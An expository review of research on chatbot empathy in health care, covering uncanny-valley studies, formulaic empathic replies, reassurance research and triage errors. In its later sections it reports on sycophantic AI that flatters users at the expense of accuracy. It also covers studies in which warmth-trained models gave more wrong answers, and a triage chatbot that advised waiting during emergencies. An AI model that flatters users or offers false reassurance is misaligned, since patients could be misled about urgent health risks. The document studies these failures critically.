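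Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Do You Feel Special When an AI Doctor Remembers You?*, tested a chatbot that recalled a patient's details. In September 2020, 212 people had two text consultations about Covid-19 risk, about ten days apart, with a "Dr. Alex". The researchers introduced Dr. Alex as a human doctor, an AI or a human doctor assisted by an AI, though a scripted chatbot wrote every message. At the second visit, Dr. Alex used half of the participants' names and remembered their earlier answers about heart disease and hand washing. The other half answered the same questions again.

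Being remembered seemed to make participants more willing to follow advice from a human or AI-assisted doctor, but less willing to follow advice from an AI. They also found an AI that remembered them more intrusive. The evidence is weak, since the combined effect of identity and memory had a p-value of 0.09 for both outcomes, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

When the researchers grouped people by which kind of doctor they thought they had met, the p-value for willingness to follow advice fell to 0.036. But that analysis loses the benefit of random assignment, and 54 of the 69 people assigned to a human doctor thought they had been talking to an AI.

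Chen and colleagues mention the uncanny valley of mind as a possible explanation, but they measured intrusiveness, a privacy concern, rather than eeriness. They also suggest that people saw the AI's memory as a "pretense", a false show of closeness. That would be a failure of authenticity, which they recommend measuring in future studies.

Sartore and Signori measured eeriness in *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*. They showed 338 women aged 40 to 80 a message recommending either a mammogram or psychotherapy. The message came from either a human professional or a hyper-realistic avatar of the same woman, openly labelled as AI, and the text was the same for both.

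| Rating, on a 7-point scale | AI avatar | Human professional |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.08 | 5.73 |
| Accuracy | 5.25 | 5.64 |
| Eeriness scale | 4.38 | 5.25 |
| Intention to act on the message | 4.82 | 4.72 |

Sartore and Signori report that the avatar seemed significantly eerier, yet it scored lower on the eeriness scale. This would make sense if higher scores mean less eerie, but they don't say which way the scale runs. If their interpretation is right, the difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium effect.

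Participants were nonetheless just as willing to book an appointment, look for more information or recommend the service. The averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 0.3 points in the human's favour to about 0.5 in the avatar's, so the avatar could still make people slightly less willing. Sartore and Signori think people care more about a message on their own health than about who delivers it. They also cite research on cancer screening in which AI avatars lowered people's intentions, and suggest that open labelling explains the different result.

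Even so, the experiment can't show a valley, because it had only two levels of human likeness. It would have needed at least a third, such as a cartoon doctor. The avatar's looks and its AI label also changed together, so the label alone may have caused some of the unease.

The nameless chatbot, Jan and the human doctor in Seitz's chest-pain experiments roughly form three levels of human likeness. For the sharing reply, warmth rose at each step but authenticity was lowest for Jan, which has the shape of a valley. But the drop in authenticity from the nameless chatbot to Jan is only 0.23 points and could easily be chance, since it comes from comparing separate experiments. The authenticity questions were about pretending and faking, so a low score doesn't mean anyone felt uneasy.

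### Disbelief as a rival explanation

Both explanations begin with the clash between "I feel your fear" and the expectation that machines don't feel. A reader can resolve it by accepting that this machine may really feel something, which makes it a strange thing to talk to and could well cause unease. Or the reader can reject the sentence as untrue, in which case the chatbot is an ordinary machine and its comfort is fake.

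If this is right, the reaction depends on what the reader already believes about machines. Gray and Wegner's participants had to accept that the computer could feel, and they were unnerved. In Stein and Ohler's scene, sympathy was eeriest when it came from an AI that supposedly acted on its own, and it is easier to imagine such an AI having real feelings. The people who disliked the sympathy of Liu and Sundar's chatbot were those who thought machines might have emotions.

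People like that were a minority in the experiment, so most patients should react with disbelief. This is consistent with the low authenticity scores for Seitz's chatbots. Ratajczyk reaches a related conclusion from the virtual reality game, that signs of feeling become eerie when they violate expectations, rather than being eerie in themselves.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about better chatbots. If there is an uncanny valley, chatbots should eventually stop seeming eerie as they write more like people. If the problem is disbelief, "I feel your fear" will sound false however good the writing gets, until people change their minds about whether machines can feel. As chatbots become more capable, more patients may come to suspect that they feel something. The disbelief account implies that those patients would find the chatbot less fake and more eerie. Nobody has yet followed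 the same users for long enough to test these predictions.

### Four hard cases

For most comforting text, the uncanny valley is only a metaphor. It may apply literally when a machine has a face or a voice, or when readers think the machine might really have feelings.

A realistic prosthetic hand differs from a real one in its grip and temperature. "I am sorry to hear that" is the same sentence whether a doctor or a chatbot sends it, so it cannot be almost human in Mori's sense. Such lines did not make Seitz's human doctor seem less authentic, so what changes is the reader's belief about the sender. A longer conversation can reveal that the sender is a machine, and Chen and colleagues suspect that their chatbot's fixed two-second delay and repeated advice did so. As far as their data show, though, participants just concluded that Dr. Alex was an AI.

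A chatbot that the patient takes for human is the closest text comes to Mori's handshake. A patient who has poured out her fear to "Dr. Alex" and then learns that it is software may feel the same jolt as someone who notices that the hand is cold. Or she may just feel cheated, which would call for an apology more than a redesign. To separate the two reactions, a researcher would have to measure both eeriness and anger at the moment of discovery, but Chen and colleagues told their participants the truth only at the end. Even before the discovery, if the sympathy seems mechanical, the patient may think she is talking to a person without feelings, like the man in Gray and Wegner's third experiment.

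A literal uncanny valley is more plausible for a synthetic voice that sighs than for text. Sound has the timing that text lacks and that matters so much in Mori's account of the smile, so a sigh in the wrong place could be as disturbing as a smile at half speed. A sigh also implies lungs and a mood without stating either, which leaves the listener no sentence to reject. However, Alipour and colleagues cite research on voices in general in which the most humanlike speech did not consistently seem eerie or reduce trust. The sigh might therefore just strike a patient as bad acting.

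Mori's hypothesis applies most directly to a doctor-like avatar, because its face can look slightly wrong. In another of Ratajczyk's experiments, people met four characters in a virtual café, ranging from clearly robotic to clearly human. The moderately humanlike one seemed the eeriest, especially to people who believed strongly that human nature is unique. This result is much closer to a real uncanny valley than anything found with text.

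Mori advised designers to stop at the first hill and make things that are appealing without passing for human, just as eyeglasses can be appealing without looking like eyes. An experiment on remote health care by Hsu and colleagues (2024), described by Ratajczyk, suggests this can work for medical avatars. People gave more and better information about a personal event to a shapeless avatar than to one that looked human, and preferred the shapeless one for embarrassing topics. What they disclosed did not depend on whether they thought an AI or a human controlled the avatar.

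## Hollowness: stock phrases, excess and warmth in the wrong place

Comfort from a chatbot can also seem hollow to a reader who has never wondered whether machines feel, because the text itself is generic, excessive or badly timed. "I am sorry to hear that" is generic if the chatbot would say the same thing to someone who had lost a parking ticket. A paragraph of sympathy is excessive if a patient with chest pain has to read through it to learn whether to call an ambulance. Any sympathy is out of place if the patient only asked whether to take a tablet with food.

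People also write hollow comfort, such as form letters of condolence. A reader who calls a chatbot's reply "fake" may mean that it is a stock phrase, that a machine can't be sorry, or both, and better writing can fix only the first problem.

### A template for comfort

The best evidence that chatbots offer formulaic comfort comes from Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. They sorted the things a supportive writer can do into ten "tactics". The examples in this table are invented for the patient with chest pain.

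| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Emotional expression | "I'm so sorry to hear that." |
| Paraphrasing | "Your chest hurts and the pain has reached your arms." |
| Validation | "Anyone would be worried." |
| Empowerment | "You're handling this well." |
| Reappraisal | "The tests may feel alarming, but they will give you an answer." |
| Advice | "Call an ambulance now." |
| Information | "Pain that spreads to the arms can be a sign of a heart attack." |
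| Questioning | "When did the pain start?" |
| Assistance | "I will do my best to help you." |
| Self-disclosure | "I had the same pain last year." |

In the first of two studies, 27 people with a background in psychology wrote 290 replies to Reddit posts from people seeking support with relationships, family, work, travel or mental health. Three language models wrote 303 replies to the same posts, and human raters marked the tactics phrase by phrase. The second study used 1,000 new posts and newer versions of the three models. Its human replies were the most upvoted Reddit comments of at least 100 words, and a language model marked the tactics.

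In the first study, people and models both used between five and six different tactics per reply, but the models used the same ones nearly every time. All of GPT-4 Turbo's replies paraphrased the post, and at least 90% of them also validated feelings, gave advice and gave information.

The order hardly varied either. In a typical reply, the model may open with a word of sympathy, then restate the person's situation and tell them that their feelings make sense. After that, it alternates between advice or information tied to the situation and brief encouragement or further validation. For the chest-pain patient, this might produce: "I'm so sorry to hear that. Chest pain that spreads to your arms would worry anyone. Please call an ambulance now, because this can be a sign of a heart attack. You were right to take it seriously. While you wait, sit down and try to keep still." The reply is sensible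 and specific, but a reply to someone with a cruel boss could follow the same steps in the same order, with a call to the personnel department in place of the ambulance.

Gueorguieva and colleagues wrote this order as a formal search pattern and counted how many replies fitted it.

| Writer | Replies that fit the template |
|---|---|
| Study 1: GPT-4 Turbo | 83% |
| Study 1: Llama 3.1 | 85% |
| Study 1: Qwen2.5 | 90% |
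| Study 1: people with a psychology background | 40% |
| Study 2: GPT-4o | 69% |
| Study 2: Llama 3.3 | 83% |
| Study 2: Qwen3 | 60% |
| Study 2: Reddit commenters | 6% |

In the model replies that fit the template, it accounted for 81% to 92% of the sequence of tactics. The researchers designed the template around replies from the first study. The second study gives a fairer estimate for models because its replies played no part in the design.

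The human figures probably exaggerate how original people are. The template excludes self-disclosure, which 68% of the Reddit comments contained, so a comment that began with a personal story didn't fit it, however conventional the rest was. Each model also answered under a fixed instruction to act as a peer supporter, while the human replies came from many people. One doctor who answers similar messages all day might be nearly as predictable as a model. Still, the template fitted most replies from all six models, so a patient who changes chatbots will probably see it again.

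In the first study, 500 people rated replies for empathy without knowing who had written them. They gave the models' formulaic replies between 4.14 and 4.20 out of 5, and the human replies 3.71. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that models score well because they have learned a pattern that people find empathic, which would help to explain why chatbots beat doctors in blind ratings. But each rater saw only four to eight replies from a mixture of writers, too few to notice a formula, and none of the posts came from a medical forum.

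### Few questions and no shared experience

The template leaves out questioning, assistance and self-disclosure. In the first study, the models asked a question in 1% to 11% of their replies, depending on the model, and offered personal help about as rarely. None claimed a personal experience, while people did so in 17% of their replies.

Models therefore tend not to write replies like the plain and helping ones to the chest-pain patient unprompted. The lack of questions is more serious, since a patient's answers help to find the cause. But the researchers had asked for a single reply of 100 to 150 words, which left little reason to ask anything. Models ask more in real conversations, as the next study shows.

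The absence of self-disclosure is easier to defend, because a chatbot that claimed to have had chest pain would be lying. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026) examines replies from a model prompted to write like a fellow caregiver. The replies take on the forms of peer support but lack the lived experience that makes one caregiver credible to another. Such claims are still tempting to add, because earlier research cited in the paper found that even one personal disclosure by a chatbot leads users to reveal more about themselves.

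### When the same person reads it again

Gueorguieva and colleagues expect people to notice the "predictable cadence" only after several conversations. A rating of one reply can't test this, so the evidence has to come from longer use.

Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, traced the tactics through 322 conversations in which people sought emotional support from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, and compared them with 50 conversations between two people. They measured "stickiness", the probability that a tactic in one reply appears again in the next. If a chatbot validates the patient's feelings in ten replies, and the next reply does so again in five of those cases, its stickiness for validation is 0.5. The models averaged between 0.50 and 0.56, and the human supporters averaged 0.27.

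Some of that gap arises because models use certain tactics often. A chatbot that gives advice in 80% of its replies will follow advice with advice about 80% of the time, even if its last message has no effect on the next. The researchers therefore also measured how often a tactic appeared when the previous reply had lacked it. The previous reply made little difference for people but a large difference for models, so models do tend to repeat tactics. Models also asked questions in only 25% to 34% of their replies, compared with 42% for people.

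Models and people both scored about 0.86 on a common measure of similarity in meaning. The sameness is therefore in what the replies do for the reader, and a developer who checks only for repeated content would miss it. People whose conversations were more repetitive in this way were less willing to come back, but the correlation was weak (−0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1). Having little to say might also explain both the repetition and the reluctance to return.

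Users complain about sameness when researchers ask them. In *MATE* (2025), people who disclosed personal matters to GPT-4o over several stages described its comfort as general agreement that would have suited any disclosure. "Everything felt so formal and formulaic", one of them said. Participants in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* used a chatbot for depression and anxiety for two weeks and found it nonjudgmental but repetitive and impersonal.

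Users of scripted chatbots make the same complaint. In *A Rule-Based Conversational Agent for Mental Health and Well-Being in Young People*, young people tested a chatbot called MYLO, and repetition was the largest problem they reported. MYLO's developers had programmed it not to repeat a question for at least 20 exchanges, but a 17-year-old still said, "I felt like I was going in circles". Rewording a question evidently doesn't help much if it serves the same purpose as the last one.

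Other results suggest that comfort does not lose its effect with repeated use. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), people who used a chatbot for social and emotional purposes rated its empathy about 35% higher at the end of the study than at the start. Those assigned to ChatGPT gave the lowest ratings at the start and showed the largest rise, 57%.

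*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment on AI that agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. The sample matched the US population. When people could choose among several styles of reply, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, even though constant validation should be the first thing to seem hollow.

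The two sets of findings can both be true. Users in *MATE* felt closer to the chatbot at every stage even though they called its replies generic, so irritation with the phrasing need not outweigh the relief of getting an answer. People who can't stand a chatbot's manner may also stop using it, so surveys of continuing users would miss them. The most important case here, a patient who reads "I'm so sorry to hear that" above every answer for a year, remains untested.

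Gueorguieva and colleagues also worry that people will pick up the template and begin to expect it from one another. An experiment in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) offers some reassurance. Participants practised supportive conversations, some with an AI coach, and their later messages did not become copies of the AI's. Messages from simulated AI supporters, by contrast, were much alike.

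### Too cold for some parents, too warm for others

Readers differ in how much comfort they find excessive. Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, asked 191 caregivers of children in the United States to judge answers to questions about common childhood infections. Medical experts at a children's hospital had checked the 40 questions, and GPT-4o answered each one in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. Each participant saw two answers to each of three questions, for a total of 1,146 evaluations. Participants rated their satisfaction with eight qualities of each answer, and with the answer as a whole, from 1 to 5.

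Before seeing any answers, nearly half of the participants rated warmth low or very low in importance. Their later scores suggest it mattered more than they thought. For each extra point of satisfaction with an answer's warmth, the odds of a higher overall score rose by a factor of 1.48.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a parent has a 50% chance of giving an answer top marks overall, which is odds of 1. If the parent is one point happier with its warmth and everything else stays the same, the odds become 1.48, which is a chance of 1.48 / 2.48, or about 60%. The same one-point increase for usefulness, the strongest of the eight qualities, has an odds ratio of 2.53 and would raise the chance to about 72%.

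The odds ratio is better evidence that the right amount of warmth matters than that more warmth is better, because participants scored how satisfied they were with the warmth, not how much of it there was. A parent who wanted a neutral answer could give one full marks, while a parent who found an answer gushing could mark it down. The same people also gave both scores, and someone in a generous mood would raise both.

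Participants disagreed about warmth more than about anything else. On an agreement scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means scores are spread evenly, warmth averaged 0.38 and accuracy 0.64. Warmth also had the lowest average satisfaction, 3.77 out of 5, and about a fifth of its scores were on the dissatisfied side.

Of 443 positive written comments, 118 praised a warm, natural or human tone. Of 415 negative ones, 77 called an answer cold and 37 called it overly empathetic. Complaints about coldness were about twice as common, but only one of the four styles was meant to be especially warm. If every complaint about excess came from that style, it drew 37 complaints in about 290 answers, or 13%. If every complaint about coldness came from the other three, they drew 77 in about 860, or 9%. The real split is unknown, but the raw counts understate how often deliberate warmth annoys people.

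Eighteen participants, about 9%, rejected any display of empathy from an AI. Their first reason was that it made the AI less credible. One said "I don't see a medical professional speaking this way" and began to doubt the information itself. The second was that sympathy takes time to read while a child is ill, and one parent had no patience for "a bunch of lame touchy-feely empathetic stuff". The third was that the sympathy seemed insincere, and participants called it "super fake" and "patronizing".

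The first two complaints would apply equally to a doctor who wrote this way, and a reader could make them without doubting the writer's feelings. Only the complaint about sincerity might depend on what the reader thinks of machines, and Huang and colleagues can't tell whether people objected to these particular sentences or to any machine that expresses emotion. Participants also read finished answers to prepared questions, so none of them was seeking help in a real situation, such as caring for a feverish child at night.

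Another group of participants accepted warmth only in some situations. One said that in an emergency they wanted to believe what they were told, without the AI "sounding more like a friend at a kitchen table". Others found warmth most welcome when the topic was alarming.

### The same chatbot, kind and annoying

People discussing their own problems disagree in similar ways. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026), 100 employees of a large US technology company each had one session with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. It led them through eleven questions about a stressful situation at work to help them see it differently. Average stress fell from 3.38 to 3.09 on a five-point scale, but the study had no comparison group, so simply writing about a problem might have helped as much.

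Several participants brought up artificial empathy without being asked. One described the chatbot as "trying too hard, like mimicking empathy but not quite getting there", and another found the mimicry annoying. A third called a message "kind" while knowing that it was automated, and a fourth said "it still felt like it was trying to be understanding". They had all used the same chatbot with the same instructions, which suggests that much of the difference came from the readers. But the wording varied between conversations, so some may have read clumsier sentences than others.

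Participants also complained about things other than feelings. One wrote, "Lots of validation. It might have been better if it had challenged me." Others thought the exchange was scripted, or were frustrated by follow-up questions they felt they had already answered. This chatbot asked far more questions than models usually do, so asking questions is not enough to keep a chatbot from seeming hollow. The questions also have to take the user's last answer into account.

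Cancer survivors raised the opposite objection. Khairat, Mehraby and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Cancer Survivors' Experience of Using AI-Based Conversational Tools*, interviewed 21 survivors of breast or prostate cancer. All of them would rather get medical advice about their cancer from a health professional. Many said chatbots had too little empathy and gave general answers that did not fit their diagnosis. One woman called AI "a cold option" compared with a person who could look her in the eye, or whose voice she could hear on the phone.

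This seems to conflict with the blind ratings in which chatbots scored as warmer than doctors. But the survivors were comparing a chatbot with the people who had treated them, and the study did not require them to have used a chatbot, so some were describing what they expected. The woman missed a human presence, which extra sentences of sympathy cannot supply. Several participants did not want empathy from a chatbot. For them, and probably for many of those who complained of general answers, a reply that took account of their type of cancer and treatment would help more than a kinder opening line.

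### Which health questions call for comfort

If people disagree this much, a chatbot might first decide whether a message needs comfort. Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, tried to set rules for that decision. They separate emotional reactions, such as "I am sorry to hear that", from interpretations, which express cognitive empathy, such as "that sounds frightening".

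By their rules, an emotional reaction is appropriate when the patient expresses or implies distress, describes symptoms of a serious illness, or asks on behalf of a child or other close relation. An interpretation is appropriate when the patient voices feelings or painful uncertainty, or describes how an illness disrupts daily life. Neither is appropriate for factual questions, routine management or neutrally described minor symptoms. For example, "What is the use of Tylenol?" warrants neither, while "I'm really scared about these chest pains" warrants an interpretation. A question about a father's severe chest pain and shortness of breath warrants an emotional reaction even though it doesn't mention fear.

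Two people in Pakistan without medical training applied these rules to 1,296 questions that patients had sent to online doctors. They agreed on whether an emotional reaction was appropriate in 76% of cases, but with only two options they would have agreed on about 49% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.52, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For interpretations, kappa was only 0.40. Some of the distinctions in the rules are subtle. In their examples, someone who wonders whether to see a doctor counts as distressed, while someone who asks whether to be concerned about a swollen ankle does not.

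Only about half of the test questions on which both annotators agreed called for either response. A chatbot that opened every answer with sympathy, as the template often does, would therefore misplace it about half the time.

GPT-4o, applying the same rules, matched the annotators on about 80% of the questions on which they agreed with one another. When it differed, it often labelled a question as needing comfort when they had not. The researchers reviewed 25 of the 100 questions in which only GPT-4o had found serious symptoms. In 44% of them, it had rated vivid but minor complaints, such as a numb lip after dental trouble, as serious. In 40% it was right, and the annotators had missed how serious the symptoms were, as with complications after a liver transplant. The rest were borderline.

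In a further 45 disagreements about emotional hardship, GPT-4o mistook physical discomfort for distress at least three-quarters of the time. Randhawa and colleagues suspect that its largely Western training data taught it to respond to small troubles with sympathy. American annotators might have agreed with it more often, and two annotators cannot represent patients in general. But the tendency fits the complaints of the parents who found the warmth excessive.

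A small model trained on the annotators' decisions matched them for 92% of test questions on emotional reactions and 87% on interpretations. These were the easier cases, because the researchers had left out every question on which the annotators disagreed. Even so, the results suggest that software could screen a message before a chatbot or a clinician answers it, so that the reply leaves out sympathy when someone only wants a factual answer, for example about Tylenol.

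The chest-pain patient is hard to classify under these rules. Pain that spreads to the arms is a serious symptom, so by Randhawa's rules the patient should get warmth. But it is also an emergency, and some of Huang's participants wanted plain authority and no friendliness in emergencies. Severity increases both the fear that comfort might ease and the danger of delaying the advice. A few words of sympathy take about a second to read, but a full opening of paraphrase and validation pushes "call an ambulance" several lines down the screen.

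## Reassurance: when an attempt to calm a patient backfires

Much of the comfort that chatbots offer is reassurance. *Developing and testing a measure of consultation-based reassurance* adopts a definition by the pain researcher Linton and colleagues, in which the caregiver intends to reduce the patient's worry but succeeds only if the patient's behaviour, understanding or thoughts change. A doctor who says "you'll be fine" may therefore fail to reassure the patient.

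Researchers distinguish two kinds of reassurance. Affective reassurance is meant to ease worry through warmth and comforting words, and cognitive reassurance is meant to ease it by explaining what is likely, what is not and what to do next. Telling a patient with chest pain "I'm sure it's nothing" is affective reassurance, while saying "Pain that gets worse when you breathe in often comes from a muscle" is cognitive.

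### What doctors' reassurance does

The psychologists Coia and Morley argued that comforting words calm a patient quickly, but the worry returns when the symptom does, because the patient has learned nothing that would help her deal with it. They argued that an explanation takes longer to work but has a lasting effect. They also thought that comfort could make an explanation less effective, since a patient who already feels better has less reason to follow it.

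Pincus, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive and affective reassurance and patient outcomes in primary care*, reviewed studies that recorded how clinicians talked to patients and then followed those patients up. The patients had back pain, other complaints without a clear cause, or the usual mix of problems people bring to a family doctor. Only 16 studies had measured both cognitive and affective reassurance. The reviewers counted "I don't think you should worry" as affective reassurance, along with warmth, empathy and a confident manner.

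| | Affective reassurance | Cognitive reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the consultation | More satisfied or better able to cope in 3 studies, less satisfied and more concerned in 2, no link in 1 | More satisfied, better able to cope or less concerned in 8 studies |
| Symptoms at follow-up | Worse in 3 studies | Better in 7 studies, no link in 2 |

Three studies also linked cognitive reassurance to less use of health care afterwards. These are correlations, and doctors may well offer the most comfort to the patients who are doing worst. That can't easily explain the whole pattern, because two of the three studies that found worse symptoms adjusted for patients' initial condition, and the third found no link between early pain and how the doctor talked. Still, Pincus and colleagues don't claim that comfort harms anyone.

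A later study by some of the same researchers weakened the case against comfort. *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes* (Holt, Mansell and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 318 people in the United Kingdom who had recently seen a doctor about low back pain, 142 of whom answered again three months later. Patients who remembered the doctor telling them that everything would be fine felt better able to cope and reported slightly less pain at three months. Cognitive reassurance was also associated with less pain, but not with less disability.

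Together, the various kinds of reassurance accounted for 69% of the variation in back patients' satisfaction with the consultation, but at most 8% of the variation in any outcome at three months. The 69% may be too high, because the same patients rated both the doctor's reassurance and their own satisfaction on one questionnaire, up to a month after the visit.

Holt and colleagues also found weak evidence that generic reassurance was associated with less depression in most patients but more depression in those at high psychological risk, such as anxious people who expected the worst. This would matter a good deal for chatbots, whose most eager users may be the most worried. But the researchers tested 16 such combinations and only this one was significant. With 16 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. The result also disappeared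 when the researchers used statistical estimates to fill in missing answers.

Explanation has the better evidence because researchers have tested it in controlled trials. *Effect of Primary Care-Based Education on Reassurance in Patients* (2015) pooled 14 trials with 4,872 people who had recent low back pain. Teaching patients about their condition reduced fear and worry by 0.21 standard deviations in the short term and 0.15 in the long term, compared with usual care or other kinds of teaching. Clinicians had to teach about 17 patients to prevent one further visit. The effects were small, though doctors produced larger ones than nurses or physiotherapists did.

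Holt and colleagues describe a rival to Coia and Morley's theory. In the rival theory, rapport makes patients trust the doctor and so take in more of the explanation. The evidence so far doesn't decide between the two theories, so it isn't a reason to drop warmth.

### Why "don't worry" can sound dismissive

A frightened patient usually has a reason for the fear, such as pain or a father who died of a heart attack. Telling the patient "Don't worry" dismisses the fear without addressing the reason for it. The patient may conclude that the doctor has not understood, or thinks the complaint is too trivial to explain.

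In the interviews for *Doctor, please tell me it's nothing serious*, patients who feared a serious disease felt reassured when the doctor explained why the complaint wasn't serious and what harmless thing was causing it. Those who worried about consequences, such as becoming disabled, felt better when they believed they could influence the problem.

Good news without an explanation often fails to reassure patients, too. According to *'No need to worry'*, a study of family doctors, earlier research on reassuring statements, for example about normal test results, had found no effect, a temporary drop in anxiety or even a rise. Most patients at clinics for new chest pain turn out to have pain that doesn't come from the heart, yet Hicks, Cocks and colleagues (2014), in *An intervention to reassure patients about test results*, note that many don't believe they have the right diagnosis. A normal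 heart tracing suggests the heart isn't the cause, but these patients are still in pain and nobody has explained why.

### Calming people who were not upset

A chatbot can also reassure someone who was not worried. In March 2026 OpenAI acknowledged in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that ChatGPT's previous everyday model, GPT-5.2 Instant, could come across as overbearing and make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". The company said the new model would use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

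Its example was a user who asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco. The old model began, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you," though the user had not suggested they were broken. Reassurance implies that there is something to fear, so unprompted reassurance can cause the worry it is meant to relieve. This is worse in a medical chat, where someone who asks which muscles a bench press strains and reads "take a breath, you're going to be okay" may start to wonder whether the chatbot has detected a health problem.

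Users had complained on Reddit that such replies made them feel "infantilized", and some cancelled their subscriptions, according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor*. The parents who called a chatbot's sympathy patronising had much the same complaint. We can't tell from complaints and a product announcement how common the problem was, or how many people liked the old tone but didn't say so.

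The new model still does this sometimes. For TechRadar's *These 5 prompts really showed how ChatGPT 5.3 still has plenty*, a journalist gave both versions the same prompts and still found awkward caveats in the new model's replies. OpenAI's own example contains some too. The new reply to the San Francisco question drops the opening line, but further down it tells the user "You might not be the problem" and, near the end, "Not a personal failure." Developers can delete a stock phrase fairly easily, but it is harder to stop a model from guessing how a user feels, as GPT-4o did when it mistook physical discomfort for distress in the study by Randhawa and colleagues.

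### When the chatbot can't answer the question

Reassuring words raise expectations, and a chatbot that then fails to help may do worse than one that offered no reassurance. The evidence comes from VaccinChat, a University of Antwerp chatbot that matched questions about Covid-19 vaccines to a fixed set of answers. *The Effects of Expressing Empathy/Autonomy Support Using a COVID-19 Vaccination Chatbot* (Trzebiński, Claessens and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 study in which 196 unvaccinated Belgian adults talked to it for three to five minutes. For about half of them, many of the answers included an extra phrase, such as "I understand your concern. This is ultimately about your own body." Other phrases praised the user for asking or stressed that the decision was theirs.

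The researchers then measured perceived autonomy, which here meant how far people felt understood, unjudged and free to choose. It averaged 2.94 out of 5 with the phrases and 3.05 without them, which is not a significant difference. The phrases lowered perceived autonomy only in conversations where VaccinChat said it did not understand in more than about 4% of its replies. At 13%, they lowered it by about 0.4 points. People who felt less autonomy were also less willing to use the chatbot again. Any effect on their intention to get vaccinated was tiny.

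The 4% figure is not a precise limit on what users will tolerate, because participants asked about eight questions each and a single "I don't understand" already came to around 12% of the answers. The analysis therefore compares 152 people who had no such failure with 44 who had at least one, and only some of those 44 saw the extra phrases. The researchers also did not assign the failures at random. People with unusual questions or deeper doubts probably ran into more of them, and may have disliked the soothing phrases because of those questions or doubts.

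VaccinChat also answered a different question from the one asked in 12.5% of its replies. These mismatched answers were about three times as common as the admitted failures, yet they did not change how people reacted to the phrases. Perhaps users notice when a chatbot admits it cannot answer but overlook a confident wrong answer. If so, the finding applies less to current chatbots, which nearly always give an answer. A worried patient would get fluent sympathy and a fluent answer, with nothing to warn her if the answer is wrong.

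Branch and Covaci argue that a user with failing memory may notice a chatbot's warmth but miss its correction. In their example, an imagined user tells the chatbot that it sounds like her daughter and asks it to come and sit with her. Their warm assistant replies that it is not her daughter and can't come, but that it can stay "here" while she calls someone. They did not test their claim with users.

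### False reassurance

False reassurance tells a patient that a dangerous condition can wait. The error is in the content, so it can occur in any tone. "See a doctor in the next two days" is false reassurance for someone having a heart attack, even if the chatbot says it coldly.

In early 2026 researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York looked for this error in ChatGPT Health, a service OpenAI had launched in January. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes their study, published in *Nature Medicine*, as the first independent evaluation of the service. The researchers wrote 60 patient cases, from minor complaints to emergencies, and three doctors decided how urgent each one was. The researchers then presented each case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race, gender and access to insurance, for a total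 of 960 exchanges, according to TechBriefly (2026).

ChatGPT Health rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* gives two examples: diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and impending respiratory failure. In both cases, ChatGPT Health advised getting checked within 24 to 48 hours. It did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke, but it unnecessarily sent roughly 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor, as Digital Health Insights (2026) reports.

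In one of the respiratory cases, the reply correctly explained the danger and then told the patient to wait. A patient who skips to the recommendation would miss the contradiction that a doctor reading the reply would spot.

The cases were written descriptions, whereas real patients might have added details, or got worse and asked again. OpenAI has since released newer models. But the result shows that an explanation alone is not enough to keep patients safe. If Coia and Morley are right that understanding outlasts comfort, a wrong explanation could keep someone at home for longer than a "don't worry" would. Patients may struggle to catch the mistake, since those in the study by Armbruster and colleagues found potentially harmful advice just as empathic and useful as the rest.

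### Does training for warmth cause wrong answers?

ChatGPT Health's errors may have nothing to do with tone. Another group of experiments tested whether warmth itself makes a model less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style. The instructions, published in the earlier preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to express empathy, validation and "sincere reassurance and encouragement" while keeping every fact unchanged. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, including GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama.

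The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. On questions from medical exams, the share of wrong answers rose by 8.6 percentage points. A model that used to get 20 in 100 wrong would now get about 29 wrong. The average rise across all four sets was 7.4 points. (The paper's abstract speaks of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages.)

The gap between warm and original models depended on what else the message contained. Sadness or a mistaken belief widened it, while admiration or deference narrowed it:

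| What the message contained | Extra wrong answers from the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| The question and some emotion | 8.9 points |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 points |
| The question, a mistaken belief and some emotion | 12.1 points |

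A patient might write, "I've been so low lately, and I think this is just a pulled muscle." The warm models did worst when a message combined a feeling with a belief that could be wrong, as this one does.

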